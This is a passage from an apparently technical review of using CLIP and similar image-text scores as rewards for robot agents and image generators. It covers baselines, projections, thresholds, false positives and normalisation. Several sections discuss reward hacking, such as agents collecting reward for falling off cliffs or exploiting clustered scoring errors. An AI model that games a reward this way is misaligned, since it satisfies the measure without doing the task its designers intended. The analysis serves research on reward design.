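Cui and colleagues nevertheless found that distance worked best when the goal was a sentence, while the cosine worked best when it was a picture. Subtracting the initial states helped in both cases. They tested this on recordings of a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, where it opened a microwave, turned a burner knob and did three similar tasks, with some failed attempts. Their measure divides each frame's score by the sum of all the scores and compares the result with an ideal in which the goal frames share the whole total equally:

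$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left|\frac{I_i}{\mu}-\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j\phi_j}\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames, $\phi_i$ is the score of frame $i$, $I_i$ is 1 for goal frames and 0 for the rest, and $\mu$ is the number of goal frames. Lower values are better.

This measure depends heavily on the constant part of the scores, which an agent in fixed-length episodes can ignore. For the first three humanoid frames, the raw cosines give 0.43. Subtracting 0.240 from each cosine lowers the measure to 0.22 without changing the order of the frames or the gaps between their scores. A method that subtracts starting states could therefore do well on this test without distinguishing goal frames from other frames any better.

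Cui and colleagues also used the scores as rewards for agents that learned from a fixed set of imperfect recordings. These agents did better than agents that copied the recordings. They report that their method picked out goal frames 14 times as well as random guessing, but the goals could be photographs or sketches as well as sentences. Rocamonde and colleagues describe the method's success with sentences as limited.

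Zhang and Chen use the gap between two cosines as the reward for their image editor, and list the cosine between image change and text change as a common alternative. That alternative suits image editing better than a task where the robot has to move across the scene, because an editor always has the original picture to subtract and most of that picture should stay the same.

### Scores over expert episodes, and pretraining

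Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, used the dot-product form with a small CLIP model. Their baseline prompt described the opposite action, such as "close microwave" for the goal "open microwave", rather than something neutral. They plotted the score over expert episodes of simulated robot-arm tasks, alongside the scores of two models trained on videos, R3M and InternVideo. All three scores were very noisy, and none rose smoothly as the expert completed the task.

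The dot-product form differs from the plain gap between cosines only by a constant, so its noisy curve is also evidence against using the plain gap with this encoder. Subtracting a second prompt didn't remove all the irrelevant variation. The encoder may have been much of the problem, as it was for the kneeling humanoid.

Adeniji and colleagues concluded that an agent was unlikely to learn a task reliably from such scores, so they used the scores only for pretraining, where the agent tries out many behaviours before it learns a task from a hand-written reward. Their method, LAMP, gives the agent a different instruction in each episode, such as picking up one of the objects on the table. Its reward is 10% image-text score and 90% a bonus for reaching states that the agent can't yet predict. A noisy score does less damage during pretraining because the agent only needs to spend more time handling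 objects, not finish a task.

The main method uses the score from R3M, which was trained on narrated videos to predict whether a sentence describes what happened between a first frame and a later one. Agents were pretrained with each of the three scores and then learned to pick up a cup. R3M gave consistently good results, and the CLIP score with the two subtractions did reasonably well.

This comparison covers a single task and may not show much about how well the scores track the instructions. In another test, the researchers replaced the instructions with lines from Shakespeare. Without the bonus for new states, agents pretrained on Shakespeare learned to pick up the cup about as well as agents pretrained on sensible instructions. With the bonus, the Shakespeare agents did much worse. Apparently even a nonsensical reward can be useful in pretraining, so the CLIP score's reasonable result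 there doesn't mean that an agent could learn a task from it alone.

### Taking the direction from pictures

Zhou and colleagues project images onto a direction that comes from other images. For each stage of a robot-arm task, their program needs a start image, a goal image, an instruction such as "robot press button" and the baseline prompt "robot arm". It applies the same operation to the text and to the frame. Given a direction $v$, the operation keeps the part of a vector $x$ that lies along $v$ and multiplies the rest by $1-\alpha$:

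$$P_v(x) = \left(\alpha\,\frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}+(1-\alpha)I\right)x$$

For the text, the direction is $g-b$. When both embeddings have length 1, exactly half of $g-b$ is the part of $g$ along that direction, so the projected goal is

$$g' = \left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)g-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,b$$

At the strength that Zhou and colleagues use, 0.8, this is $0.6g-0.4b$. The text projection is therefore another weighted difference between the two prompts.

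For the frame, the direction $v$ runs from the start image's embedding $e_0$ to the goal image's. The program projects the change since the start and then adds the start back:

$$s' = e_0+P_v(s-e_0)$$

The reward is the cosine between $s'$ and $g'$. Unlike the method of Rocamonde and colleagues, this doesn't shrink the reward's scale, because a cosine ignores the lengths of its vectors. With only the text projected, the humanoid scores 0.131 standing, 0.158 crouching, 0.185 kneeling and 0.152 in the close-up. Kneeling now scores 0.054 more than standing, up from 0.030, and the close-up falls below crouching.

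Projecting onto the direction between the start and goal images can remove variation that comparing sentences can't detect. Suppose a shadow crosses the table and raises the cosine with the goal prompt but not with the baseline prompt. If the start and goal images have the same lighting, the shadow's effect is mostly at right angles to the direction between them, and the projection cuts it to a fifth of its original size.

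Zhou and colleagues prove that their projection improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $(1-\alpha)^{-2}$, which is 25 at their setting. The proof is correct, but it depends on defining everything along the image direction as signal and everything at right angles to it as noise. A disturbance along that direction therefore stays at full strength. This would happen if the goal image were slightly brighter than the start image and the lights came up during the episode. The factor also applies to the energy of the embedding, not to the reward. They assume that position along the line rises with progress, at least on average.

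A second result concerns the reward. With the noise gone, it rises along the line only if

$$\cos(v,g') > \cos(s',g')\,\cos(s',v)$$

This is a mild requirement. If the start and goal images have a cosine of 0.9, the last factor stays between about −0.22 and 0.22. Image-text cosines are also small, so the right-hand side stays close to zero. In effect, the change in the picture has to point at least slightly towards the text. But an encoder that represents the task poorly could fail to meet even this requirement, and the reward would then fall as the arm approached the goal.

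On successful runs, where the raw score had been erratic, the projected score rose steadily. Some of this improvement comes from the set-up. A successful run begins near the start image and ends near the goal image, so its position on the line has to go from about 0 to about 1. The steady rise in between is the informative part. Failed runs would be a harder test, since the projection might also give a high score to an arm that looks right but hasn't moved the object.

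When the researchers removed the projection from their full method, agents reached the same final success but took considerably longer. Removing the division into stages had a similar effect. In a separate test on opening a drawer, the researchers varied the strength of the projection. Without projection, learning was slower and the final success rate was lower, which doesn't quite agree with the first result. At very high strengths, results varied more between training runs. Intermediate strengths were the most reliable, as they were for the kneeling humanoid.

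In these tests, the image-text score had a weight of only 0.05 alongside the reward for completing the task. This is probably why agents could succeed without the projection, since the simulator signaled when they had finished and the score only helped them get there. The researchers write that goal-baseline projection lacks the adaptability needed for complex tasks, but they didn't include it among the methods they compared, so they didn't directly test text directions against image directions.

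The method's main drawback is that it needs a goal image. Cui and colleagues point out that somebody usually has to carry out the task to produce one, which defeats much of the purpose of an autonomous robot. Zhou and colleagues first collected goal images by hand from the simulator, then tried generating them. A language model split each instruction into stages, and an image generator drew the goal of each stage. Agents trained with the generated images learned faster and achieved better final results than agents trained with real frames, though their progress was less even. Zhou and colleagues think an image generated from a sentence matches that sentence better than a real frame full of incidental detail. They also warn that a generator can draw physically impossible scenes, which would point the projection in the wrong direction.

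## When should the score become a yes-or-no reward?

Softmax and projected rewards give the agent credit for partial success, so a robot that crouches but never kneels still gets a good share of the reward for kneeling. A thresholded reward removes this partial credit by giving 1 above a threshold $\beta$ and 0 below it. The result depends on which score the program thresholds, as the four frames show.

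| Score and threshold | Standing | Crouching | Kneeling | Standing, closer to the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine above 0.260 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw cosine above 0.272 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Softmax reward above 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax reward above 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No threshold on the raw cosine can accept the kneeling frame and reject the close-up, because a threshold doesn't change how the frames rank. The comparison with the baseline prompt therefore has to come before the threshold. On the softmax reward, a threshold of 0.5 also accepts the crouching robot, which scores 0.62, while a threshold of 0.8 accepts only the kneeling one.

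### What the agent gains and loses

Small fluctuations below the threshold earn nothing. Suppose a standing robot's softmax reward is 0.20 in one corner of the room and 0.35 in another, where the light is better. Under the plain softmax reward, spending a 100-step episode in the better corner adds 15 to the return, more than 15 times what a single step of kneeling earns. With a threshold of 0.8, both corners earn zero. Near the threshold, however, small fluctuations are amplified, since a rise from 0.79 to 0.81 changes the reward from 0 to 1.

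A thresholded reward also makes it safe to end the episode at the first success. With the plain softmax reward, that rule would teach the robot to avoid kneeling, because crouching for 100 steps returns 12.4 at a discount factor of 0.95, whereas kneeling at once returns 0.88 and ends the episode. With the threshold, frames before success get zero reward, so holding a nearly correct pose adds nothing to the return. If the robot succeeds at step $T$, its return is $\gamma^{T-1}$, which is 0.38 at step 20 and 0.14 at step 40, so it also learns to kneel quickly.

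Ending the episode works for goals that only have to be reached, such as opening an app. It works less well for poses, because a robot that passes through a kneeling position while falling over would get the full reward. For a pose, the program can let the episode continue and give a reward of 1 for every step with a score above the threshold, or require the score to stay above the threshold for several frames in a row.

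The main drawback of a yes-or-no reward is that it gives exploration no guidance. If a randomly acting robot kneels in one episode out of 10,000, it needs about a million steps to get its first reward, and until then crouching is rewarded no more than lying down. False positives, meaning rewards for frames that don't show the goal, also do more damage than they do with a continuous score. Each one ends the episode with full reward, so the agent learns the wrong behaviour as strongly as it would learn the right one from a real success.

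### Training on the thresholded reward alone

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues trained agents using only a yes-or-no reward. They computed a softmax over the current goal and a fixed sample of other tasks, and gave a reward of 1 if the goal's probability exceeded $\beta$. The episode ended then or when time ran out. They used the simulator's ground-truth reward only to evaluate the agents. They kept the CLIP models frozen and didn't tune them on images from either test environment.

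One environment was Playhouse, a simulated home that the agent sees from its own viewpoint. The agent had to find an object and get as close to it as possible, lift an object, or put one object near another. The other environment was AndroidEnv, an emulated phone that the agent operates by swiping, touching and typing. There it had to open a named app, either from a set of ten common apps or from a larger set that added fifty less familiar ones. A single policy received the goal as text and had to handle many goals, including some held out from training.

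If $\beta$ is at least 0.5, a frame can count as a success for at most one goal on the list, because a goal's probability exceeds one half only when its exponentiated score is larger than the sum of all the other prompts' exponentiated scores. That works well for apps, since a phone usually shows one at a time. It could cause missed successes in Playhouse, where an agent may be standing next to both a cup and a ball. Baumli and colleagues don't report which $\beta$ they used or how many other tasks they sampled.

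In both environments, the true reward rose with the encoder's reward, but a gap between the two remained throughout. The researchers attribute the gap to errors in the encoder's reward, though part of it could arise because they measured the encoder's reward on the training goals and the true reward on the held-out goals.

They report no reward hacking, which they define as the true reward falling while the encoder's reward keeps rising. This result covers only their training budget, so hacking might still have appeared in a longer run. The definition also excludes an agent that learns to steadily trigger false positives on a tenth of its goals, since that would produce a persistent gap between the two rewards without any fall in the true reward. Training on many goals at once may also have helped, because a behavior that wrongly scores well on one prompt earns little reward on the others.

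Baumli and colleagues measured the reward's accuracy by comparing it with the ground truth on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings at different values of $\beta$. Precision is the share of rewarded frames that really show the goal, and recall is the share of goal frames that earn the reward. Raising $\beta$ never raises recall and usually raises precision. Each encoder gives a precision-recall curve, and a better encoder has higher precision at the same recall.

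The curves improved as the models grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and agents trained on the larger models' rewards earned higher true returns on held-out tasks. The test on recordings therefore predicted which reward would train better agents. Encoder size also mattered for the kneeling humanoid, where only the largest encoder worked.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. On the phone tasks, the researchers compared "Open [TASK]", "Open the [TASK] app", "Screenshot of [TASK]" and "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", and the more specific descriptions produced better agents. They attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which describe what a picture shows, so a description of the finished state helps more than a command such as "open".

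A more detailed prompt can make CLIP less accurate. In *Language as a Label*, Tang and Jacob (2025) classified 285 photographs of people as sitting, standing, or walking/running. CLIP got 71% right with bare labels such as "a photo of a person sitting" and 53% with short descriptions such as "a person seated on a chair". A designer has to test wordings on the actual task and reset the threshold whenever the wording changes.

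### Setting the threshold from labelled frames

A threshold borrowed from elsewhere can be unsuitable even when the score ranks images well. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on long captions, a score that correlated strongly with human judgements had a constant offset. The offset doesn't change the ranking, but it puts a fixed threshold in the wrong place. A few labelled frames from the agent's own environment are enough to find such an offset.

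Suppose someone labels 10 kneeling frames and 40 others, and the program computes the softmax reward for each. Invented scores might give the following counts.

| Threshold | Kneeling frames accepted, out of 10 | Other frames accepted, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.9 may be better than 0.7, even though 0.7 misses nothing, because a false positive ends the episode, while missing a real success usually delays the reward by a few steps. A robot that holds a pose produces many frames, and one accepted frame is enough. If each kneeling frame had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, the program would miss ten in a row less than 3% of the time.

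Forty frames can't show that false positives are rare, however. Even if the true rate were 7%, a sample of 40 would contain no false positives about one time in twenty. Frames from the same recording are also nearly identical, so 40 of them provide less evidence than 40 independent frames would.

Labelling whole episodes is a better use of the effort. The program sets the threshold at the highest score reached in any failed episode. With 19 failed episodes, the chance that the next one exceeds the threshold is at most 1 in 20, provided it comes from the same kind of behaviour. This holds however strongly the frames within an episode depend on each other. As the agent learns, its failures change and the bound no longer applies, so the designer has to repeat the labelling.

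### Two hundred chances to be wrong

A false-positive rate of 1% per frame sounds low, but an agent that never reaches the goal in a 200-frame episode gives the reward 200 chances to be wrong. If the errors were independent, the probability of at least one would be

$$1-0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

About 87% of failed episodes would end in a false success. Reducing that to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.026% per frame, or one frame in 3,900.

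Real errors aren't independent. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so if the encoder is wrong about one, it will probably be wrong about the next. If errors come in blocks of 20 frames, the episode has only ten independent chances for an error, and false successes occur in about 10% of episodes. In the extreme case, the encoder is wrong about every frame in one episode out of a hundred and right about all the others.

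This clustering helps at the start of training but becomes dangerous later. Errors cluster because something in the scene causes them, such as a certain pose or camera distance, and an agent that controls the cause can collect the reward every time. An error rate of 1% measured before training could then greatly underestimate the rate during training.

Random errors weaken the learning signal even though the agent can't exploit them. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a 1% chance of a false positive on each frame, an agent that does nothing useful has an expected return of 0.17, while one that would reach the goal at step 40 has an expected return of 0.24. The advantage of pursuing the goal is therefore about 0.08, compared with 0.14 without errors.

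Because success is rare, precision on a test set is also a poor guide. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of goal frames and 1% of the others. If a tenth of the test frames show the goal, its precision is 91%. Early in training, when perhaps one frame in a thousand shows the goal, the same threshold has a precision of 8%, so more than nine in ten rewards are false.

### What false positives do to learning

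Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested how much such errors matter. Their agents followed lists of written instructions in three games. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to collect keys and find its way through dangerous rooms. In Minigrid, it has to touch objects in a given order, and in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, it has to work towards mining a diamond. The games rarely give rewards, so a CLIP model tuned on expert play supplied extra reward for matching the current instruction.

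The tuned model still gave high scores to behaviour that failed the instruction. It did so when the researchers reversed a recording, added "do not" to the instruction, or swapped the order of two steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs.

To separate the effect of false positives from CLIP's other weaknesses, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with rewards computed from the game's internal state and deliberately added errors. All the agents below also received an exploration bonus and had to cross three rooms, then leave through a door. The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so a higher score means faster learning.

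| Extra reward for following instructions | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Also pays a little near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Ignores the order of the instructions | 0.051 | 16.7% |

An agent with no instruction reward is equivalent to one whose reward model misses every success, and it learned much faster than either agent that received false-positive rewards. When the reward ignored the order of instructions, agents kept following the last one, heading for the door without fetching the key that opens it. In a separate test, deleting some correct rewards also did less harm than adding small rewards in the wrong places.

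Huang and colleagues support this by proving an upper limit on the performance an agent can lose by following an imperfect guide. If the guide is suitably pessimistic, one term of that limit can't be positive. This isn't guaranteed if the guide overestimates some states. But a higher limit doesn't prove a larger loss, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

Their remedy is to give a reward of 1 the first time a score passes a high threshold, then move on to the next instruction. The original method instead gave the score itself as the reward, repeatedly, until the total reached a cap. The table compares the two methods for a model that scores the current frame and one that scores a stretch of play. The numbers summarise success across each game's subtasks, on scales that differ between games.

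| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus only | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Current frame, repeated score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Current frame, one-time binary | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Stretch of play, repeated score | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Stretch of play, one-time binary | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |

The reported average improvement from the binary reward is 36.5%, but nearly all of it comes from Minigrid, where the gains were 151% and 53%. The average over the other two games is under 4%. The binary reward clearly beat having no instruction reward only in Minigrid, and even there an exploration bonus alone did much better. The new reward is also given only once, as well as being binary, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the threshold itself contributed.

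The binary reward did better when combined with a correction and the exploration bonus. Huang and colleagues subtracted from each reward the share of recent steps on which that instruction had passed the threshold, so an instruction that passed 30% of the time gave a reward of 0.7. With both additions, the current-frame model reached 0.267 in Montezuma's Revenge and 57.7 in Minigrid, both above the bonus alone. In Crafter, it reached only 11.0. The correction penalised actions that agents must repeat to survive, such as drinking, and the fixed list of instructions didn't cover zombie attacks. Poor results in Crafter therefore aren't clear evidence about false positives.

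The paper sets the threshold using only examples of success, aiming to recognise at least 90% of them. The threshold should therefore be the 10th percentile of their scores, which 90% of the successes exceed. The paper's pseudocode instead takes the 90th percentile, which would reject about nine successes in ten. The reported recall of 95–98% suggests that the experiments used a low percentile, but anyone copying the pseudocode should check which percentile it takes. Setting the threshold from successes alone also doesn't show how many failures would pass it.

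According to the paper, agents can do badly even when the reward model's precision on test data is 0.98. This is consistent with the arithmetic on rare successes, but the 0.98 figure is doubtful. The paper also reports a recall of 0.97 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.85 for the same model, which imply a precision of about 0.76. The figures agree only if they were averaged in different ways.

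### Encoders that output a probability

Choosing a threshold would be easier if the encoder gave the probability that an image matches a sentence, without needing other prompts. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, introduced an encoder, SigLIP, that appears to do so. Its training treats every image-text pair in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question and computes

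$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(t\,s\cdot g+b)\big)}$$

The multiplier $t$ corresponds to CLIP's inverse temperature, and $b$ is a bias. Training adjusts both, starting from $t = 10$ and $b = -10$. These starting values give an unrelated pair with a cosine of 0 a probability of 0.005%, which is sensible because only 0.003% of the possible pairs in a batch of 32,768 images are true matches.

Unlike CLIP's loss, this loss determines the overall level of the scores, because adding a constant to every exponent would make some of the yes-or-no answers worse. Each pair therefore gets an absolute probability, so the designer doesn't have to worry about leaving a prompt off the list.

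The benefit to an agent is limited because, with one goal prompt, $P$ rises with the cosine and so ranks frames exactly as SigLIP's raw cosine does. For example, if SigLIP's training ended with $t = 100$ and $b = -12$, a threshold of 0.5 on the probability would be the same as a threshold of 0.12 on the cosine.

Another problem is that the designer wants to know whether a frame shows the goal, but the probability estimates whether an image and a text are a real pair in a batch of web data, where nearly all wrong texts describe something unrelated. An agent's wrong frames are near misses, such as a crouching robot, and the share of its frames that show the goal differs from the one in 32,768 pairs that are real in the batch. If half of the agent's frames showed the goal, correcting for the share alone with Bayes' rule would raise a probability of 0.1% to 97%. Even that correction assumes that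 the agent's failures look like random web pictures.

Evidence on SigLIP's calibration comes from photographs. A model is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports average gaps of about 1% to 13% between confidence and accuracy, depending on the image-classification benchmark. But as *BiCLIP* (2026) explains, classification with SigLIP typically replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over all the classes. This cancels the bias and discards the score's absolute level, which a threshold depends on.

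*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) tested a method that lists the most likely classes for an image, adding up their probabilities until they reach a set total. Using sigmoid probabilities directly, the method listed 568 classes per image on average, compared with about five after a softmax. The sigmoid probabilities don't add up to 1 across classes, so the method's total has no clear meaning. A thresholded reward avoids this problem because it uses only one probability, but the result doesn't show that this probability is reliable.

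In the test closest to the humanoid task, which used photographs of postures, Tang and Jacob found that SigLIP was 37% accurate with bare labels, barely above chance for three postures. A result so close to chance could come from a fault in the set-up, though, since SigLIP classifies 73% of photographs correctly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They also argue that SigLIP's confidence is harder to correct with a single temperature than CLIP's, because its training doesn't make classes compete. Nobody seems to have tested whether SigLIP's probabilities are calibrated on an agent's frames, so a designer should set the threshold from labelled frames, as with CLIP.

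### Thresholds on a model's "yes"

The same choice arises with generative models, which can give written answers to questions about a video. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one to decide which simulated robot attempts were good enough to train on. When asked for a plain yes or no, the model accepted 8 of 18 failed attempts and rejected 7 of 22 successful ones. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced false positives.

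*TOPReward* (2026) also derives its score from such word probabilities. On 279 real robot attempts, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time with a smaller model and 97% with a larger one. Those figures measure ranking, so a user still has to find a threshold. Both methods score each attempt once, as a whole, so a failure has one chance of being accepted instead of 200.

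## What changes when scores are normalised within an episode, a batch or a prompt?

A threshold depends on one score level meaning success, but that level can shift with the lighting, the camera or the prompt. Normalisation deals with such shifts by measuring each score against a set of other scores. Min-max scaling turns the lowest score $x_{\min}$ in the set into 0 and the highest, $x_{\max}$, into 1:

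$$r = \frac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$$

Standardisation subtracts the set's mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$r = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Fixed linear rescaling converts each score without using any others. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write code for drawings, and converts the cosine between drawing and caption to the range 0 to 1 with (cos + 1)/2. On its own, this hardly helps, because real scores fill only a small part of the range from −1 to 1. Scores between 0.24 and 0.29 end up between 0.62 and 0.645, a band half as wide. A standing robot would get 98% of a kneeling robot's reward, compared with 89% without rescaling.

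The choice of formula matters less than the choice of which scores to compute the statistics from. If the program computes the statistics once and keeps them fixed, both formulas only shift and scale the reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged in episodes of fixed length. If the statistics come from the agent's own behaviour, the agent can raise its reward by changing the scores its frames are compared with.

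### Statistics from one episode

Per-episode normalisation removes anything that shifts all the scores in an episode equally. Suppose a lamp is off and every score falls by 0.020. A robot kneeling in the dim room scores 0.250, less than a robot crouching in the bright room, which scores 0.255. Min-max scaling within each episode gives 0 for standing and 1 for kneeling in both rooms. It also cancels scaling that affects all the scores equally, such as clutter that shrinks each by 2%. The rewards always span 0 to 1. It can't remove the effect of anything that changes during the episode, so a robot that walks up to the camera still gets the top reward.

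The drawback is that the highest-scoring frame of every episode gets a reward of 1, whether or not it shows the goal. In an episode that contains only standing and crouching, crouching gets a reward of 1, the same as kneeling in a successful episode. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for three ten-frame episodes.

| Episode | Raw scores | Min-max scaling | Standardisation | First frame's score subtracted |
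|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standing, 9 crouching | 2.535 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 1 standing, 5 crouching, 4 kneeling | 2.595 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.195 |
| 10 standing | 2.400 | undefined | undefined | 0 |

The episode with kneeling has the highest raw total, but after min-max scaling its total is well below that of the episode that never gets past crouching. By kneeling at the end, the robot halves the reward for the five earlier crouching frames. A frame's reward therefore depends on later frames, so the program can't compute it until the episode is over, and the agent can't predict it from the current state.

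Standardising scores within an episode gives every episode the same undiscounted total, however well the agent did, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. With discounting, success gets a lower return than failure, because early frames count for more and a successful robot has its lowest scores early. For example, with a discount factor of 0.95, a robot that stands for 5 steps and then kneels for 95 gets a return of −16.2. A robot that stands throughout gets a return of 0, because its scores never deviate from their mean and programs usually add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

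How much this harms learning depends on the algorithm. Soft actor-critic learns from single stored steps, so in effect it averages the rewards stored for the same pose. Under standardisation it might still learn to kneel, since kneeling frames have positive rewards and standing frames have negative or zero ones. Under min-max scaling, crouching gets a reward of 1.0 in episodes without kneeling and 0.5 in episodes with it. If one episode in a hundred includes kneeling, crouching averages 0.995, so the robot has almost no incentive to kneel for a reward of 1.0. If half of them do, the average falls to 0.75. The incentive to kneel is therefore weakest early in training, when the robot rarely kneels.

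Min-max scaling can also amplify noise. If a robot stands still while its score flickers between 0.239 and 0.241, scaling stretches the flicker over the whole range from 0 to 1. In an episode that includes kneeling, the same flicker would change the reward by less than 0.07. Setting a minimum for the divisor limits the amplification, but the designer then has to know how large a meaningful range is. A single outlier can instead shrink a meaningful difference. If one odd frame in the kneeling episode scores 0.320, the difference in reward between standing and kneeling falls from 1 to 0.375.

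Subtracting the first frame's score also removes a constant shift in lighting or camera position, without making rewards depend on later frames. In the table, it keeps the episodes in the order of their raw totals. It doesn't widen the range, but the designer can divide the result by a fixed number, such as 0.03, chosen from a few test recordings. It assumes that every episode starts equally far from the goal, and it carries any error in the first frame's score into every later reward. An error of 0.005 changes the return of a 100-step episode by 0.10, a sixth of what the robot gains by kneeling throughout. Averaging the scores of the first few frames would reduce this error, provided the robot has barely moved by then.

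### Statistics from a batch or from the whole of training

Running normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of all the scores so far. Because these change slowly, it shifts and scales scores from around the same time by nearly the same amounts, so crouching can't score as high as kneeling just because the episode contained nothing better. But a shift that affects only one episode, such as the one caused by the lamp, stays in the reward.

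The statistics still drift as the agent improves. If 90% of frames early in training show standing, 9% crouching and 1% kneeling, standardisation gives a kneeling frame a reward of 5.5 and a crouching frame 2.6. Later, when 80% of frames show kneeling and the rest are split equally between the other two poses, kneeling earns only 0.5. An algorithm that learns from stored experience would then train on old crouching frames with higher rewards than recent kneeling ones. To avoid this, the program can store the raw scores and normalise them when it draws them from the buffer, or freeze the statistics after an initial period. If the agent can end the episode, subtracting the mean causes the problem described earlier for any negative constant.

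Batch statistics come from the most recent set of episodes. In the humanoid experiments, Rocamonde and colleagues scored 3,200 frames (32 episodes) at a time, which would make a natural batch. A small batch gives noisier statistics than a running average, and the agent's reward then depends partly on which other episodes are in the batch.

When one agent learns several tasks, normalising their scores with shared statistics skews the rewards. Images of the Meta-World pushing task scored low with every instruction, so shared statistics would give most pushing frames a negative reward and most frames of other tasks a positive one. Separate statistics for each prompt remove this difference between tasks.

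### What agents have been trained on

Published comparisons of the same agent with and without per-episode or running normalisation of an image-text score are hard to find. The arithmetic above implies specific failures, but how badly they would affect a real agent is unknown.

The reward formulas of Rocamonde and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues and *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* don't use statistics from the agent's episodes. The agents may still have received normalised rewards, because the training software can normalise them automatically.

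*RoboCLIP* (2023) gives the agent a reward of zero at every step except the last. The last reward is the similarity, "without scaling", between the embedding of the whole episode's video and that of a task description or demonstration. This reward can't be normalised within an episode, because a single number minus its own mean is zero, so normalising it requires comparing the episode with others.

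### Comparing attempts at the same prompt

Normalising within a prompt is common when training models to produce images or captions, and most of the evidence on normalised CLIP scores comes from that work. The model makes several attempts at one prompt, and the training program scores each attempt and subtracts the group's average. The result, called an advantage, is positive for attempts that scored above the average. Training makes those attempts more likely and the rest less likely. The advantages in a group add up to zero, as standardised rewards in an episode do. But here the program compares whole attempts, so a higher-scoring attempt still gets a higher advantage.

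Subtracting each prompt's average score also removes the effect of some prompts tending to score higher than others. For example, the untuned image generator in *ReCAST* had an average CLIP score of 0.271 on one set of prompts and 0.240 on another, so a score of 0.255 could be below average for a prompt in the first set but above average for one in the second.

*Test-Time Adaptation with CLIP Reward for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the average score but does not divide by the standard deviation. The method briefly retrains a model on each new, unlabelled test image. The score is 2.5 times the cosine, with negative values set to zero. Because it is never negative, using it directly would encourage every caption or class the model tries, including bad ones. For example, two captions with cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 score 0.75 and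 0.625, so training would make both more likely. Subtracting the average changes the scores to 0.0625 and −0.0625, so training encourages the first caption and discourages the second.

This raised a CLIP model's accuracy from 47.9% to 73.7% on a set of photographs chosen to be hard to classify. The larger CLIP model that supplied the reward scored only 68.8% by itself, so the smaller model hadn't just copied it. Image captions also improved.

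Zhao and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attempt to train a captioning model on the CLIP score alone, which subtracted the score of the model's own most likely caption as a baseline. The model's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 110.3 to 11.2. Zhao and colleagues credit their own success to their choice of baseline and candidates. But they retrained the captioning models for only four steps per image and by default restored the original weights afterwards, which left the models little time to learn to exploit the CLIP score. They also don't compare baselines under otherwise equal conditions.

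### CLIP as a reward for image generators

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also divides by the group's standard deviation. For attempt $j$ in a group with scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{R_j-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

*Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO to Show-o, an image generator that starts from a fully masked image and fills in the parts it is most confident about first. The method, Mask-GRPO, generates six images per prompt, scores each finished image with CLIP, and assigns the same advantage to every step in generating that image.

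The generator's overall score on GenEval, which checks whether images show the right objects in the right number, colour and position, rose from 0.53 to 0.73, although the training prompts didn't resemble the test prompts. Counting improved from 0.49 to 0.69, and matching colours to objects from 0.28 to 0.59. These gains need explaining because CLIP is known to be weak at both tasks.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that GRPO needs only "relative correctness". For the prompt "a photo of four vases", CLIP only has to score an image with four vases above the others in the group, even if it can't count them. They tested this with ten such prompts, making a correct image for each and then halving or doubling the number in the prompt. The average cosine was 0.352 with the right number, 0.310 with half and 0.317 with double. The right number scored highest for all ten images, although for the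 image of four handbags it scored only 0.006 higher than eight.

This test keeps the image and changes the prompt, whereas training with GRPO keeps the prompt and compares images, which also differ in style, background and layout. A generator's counting errors are also often smaller than a factor of two. The experiment therefore shows that CLIP is sensitive to number, but not that it would rank an image with the correct four vases above a more attractive image of three.

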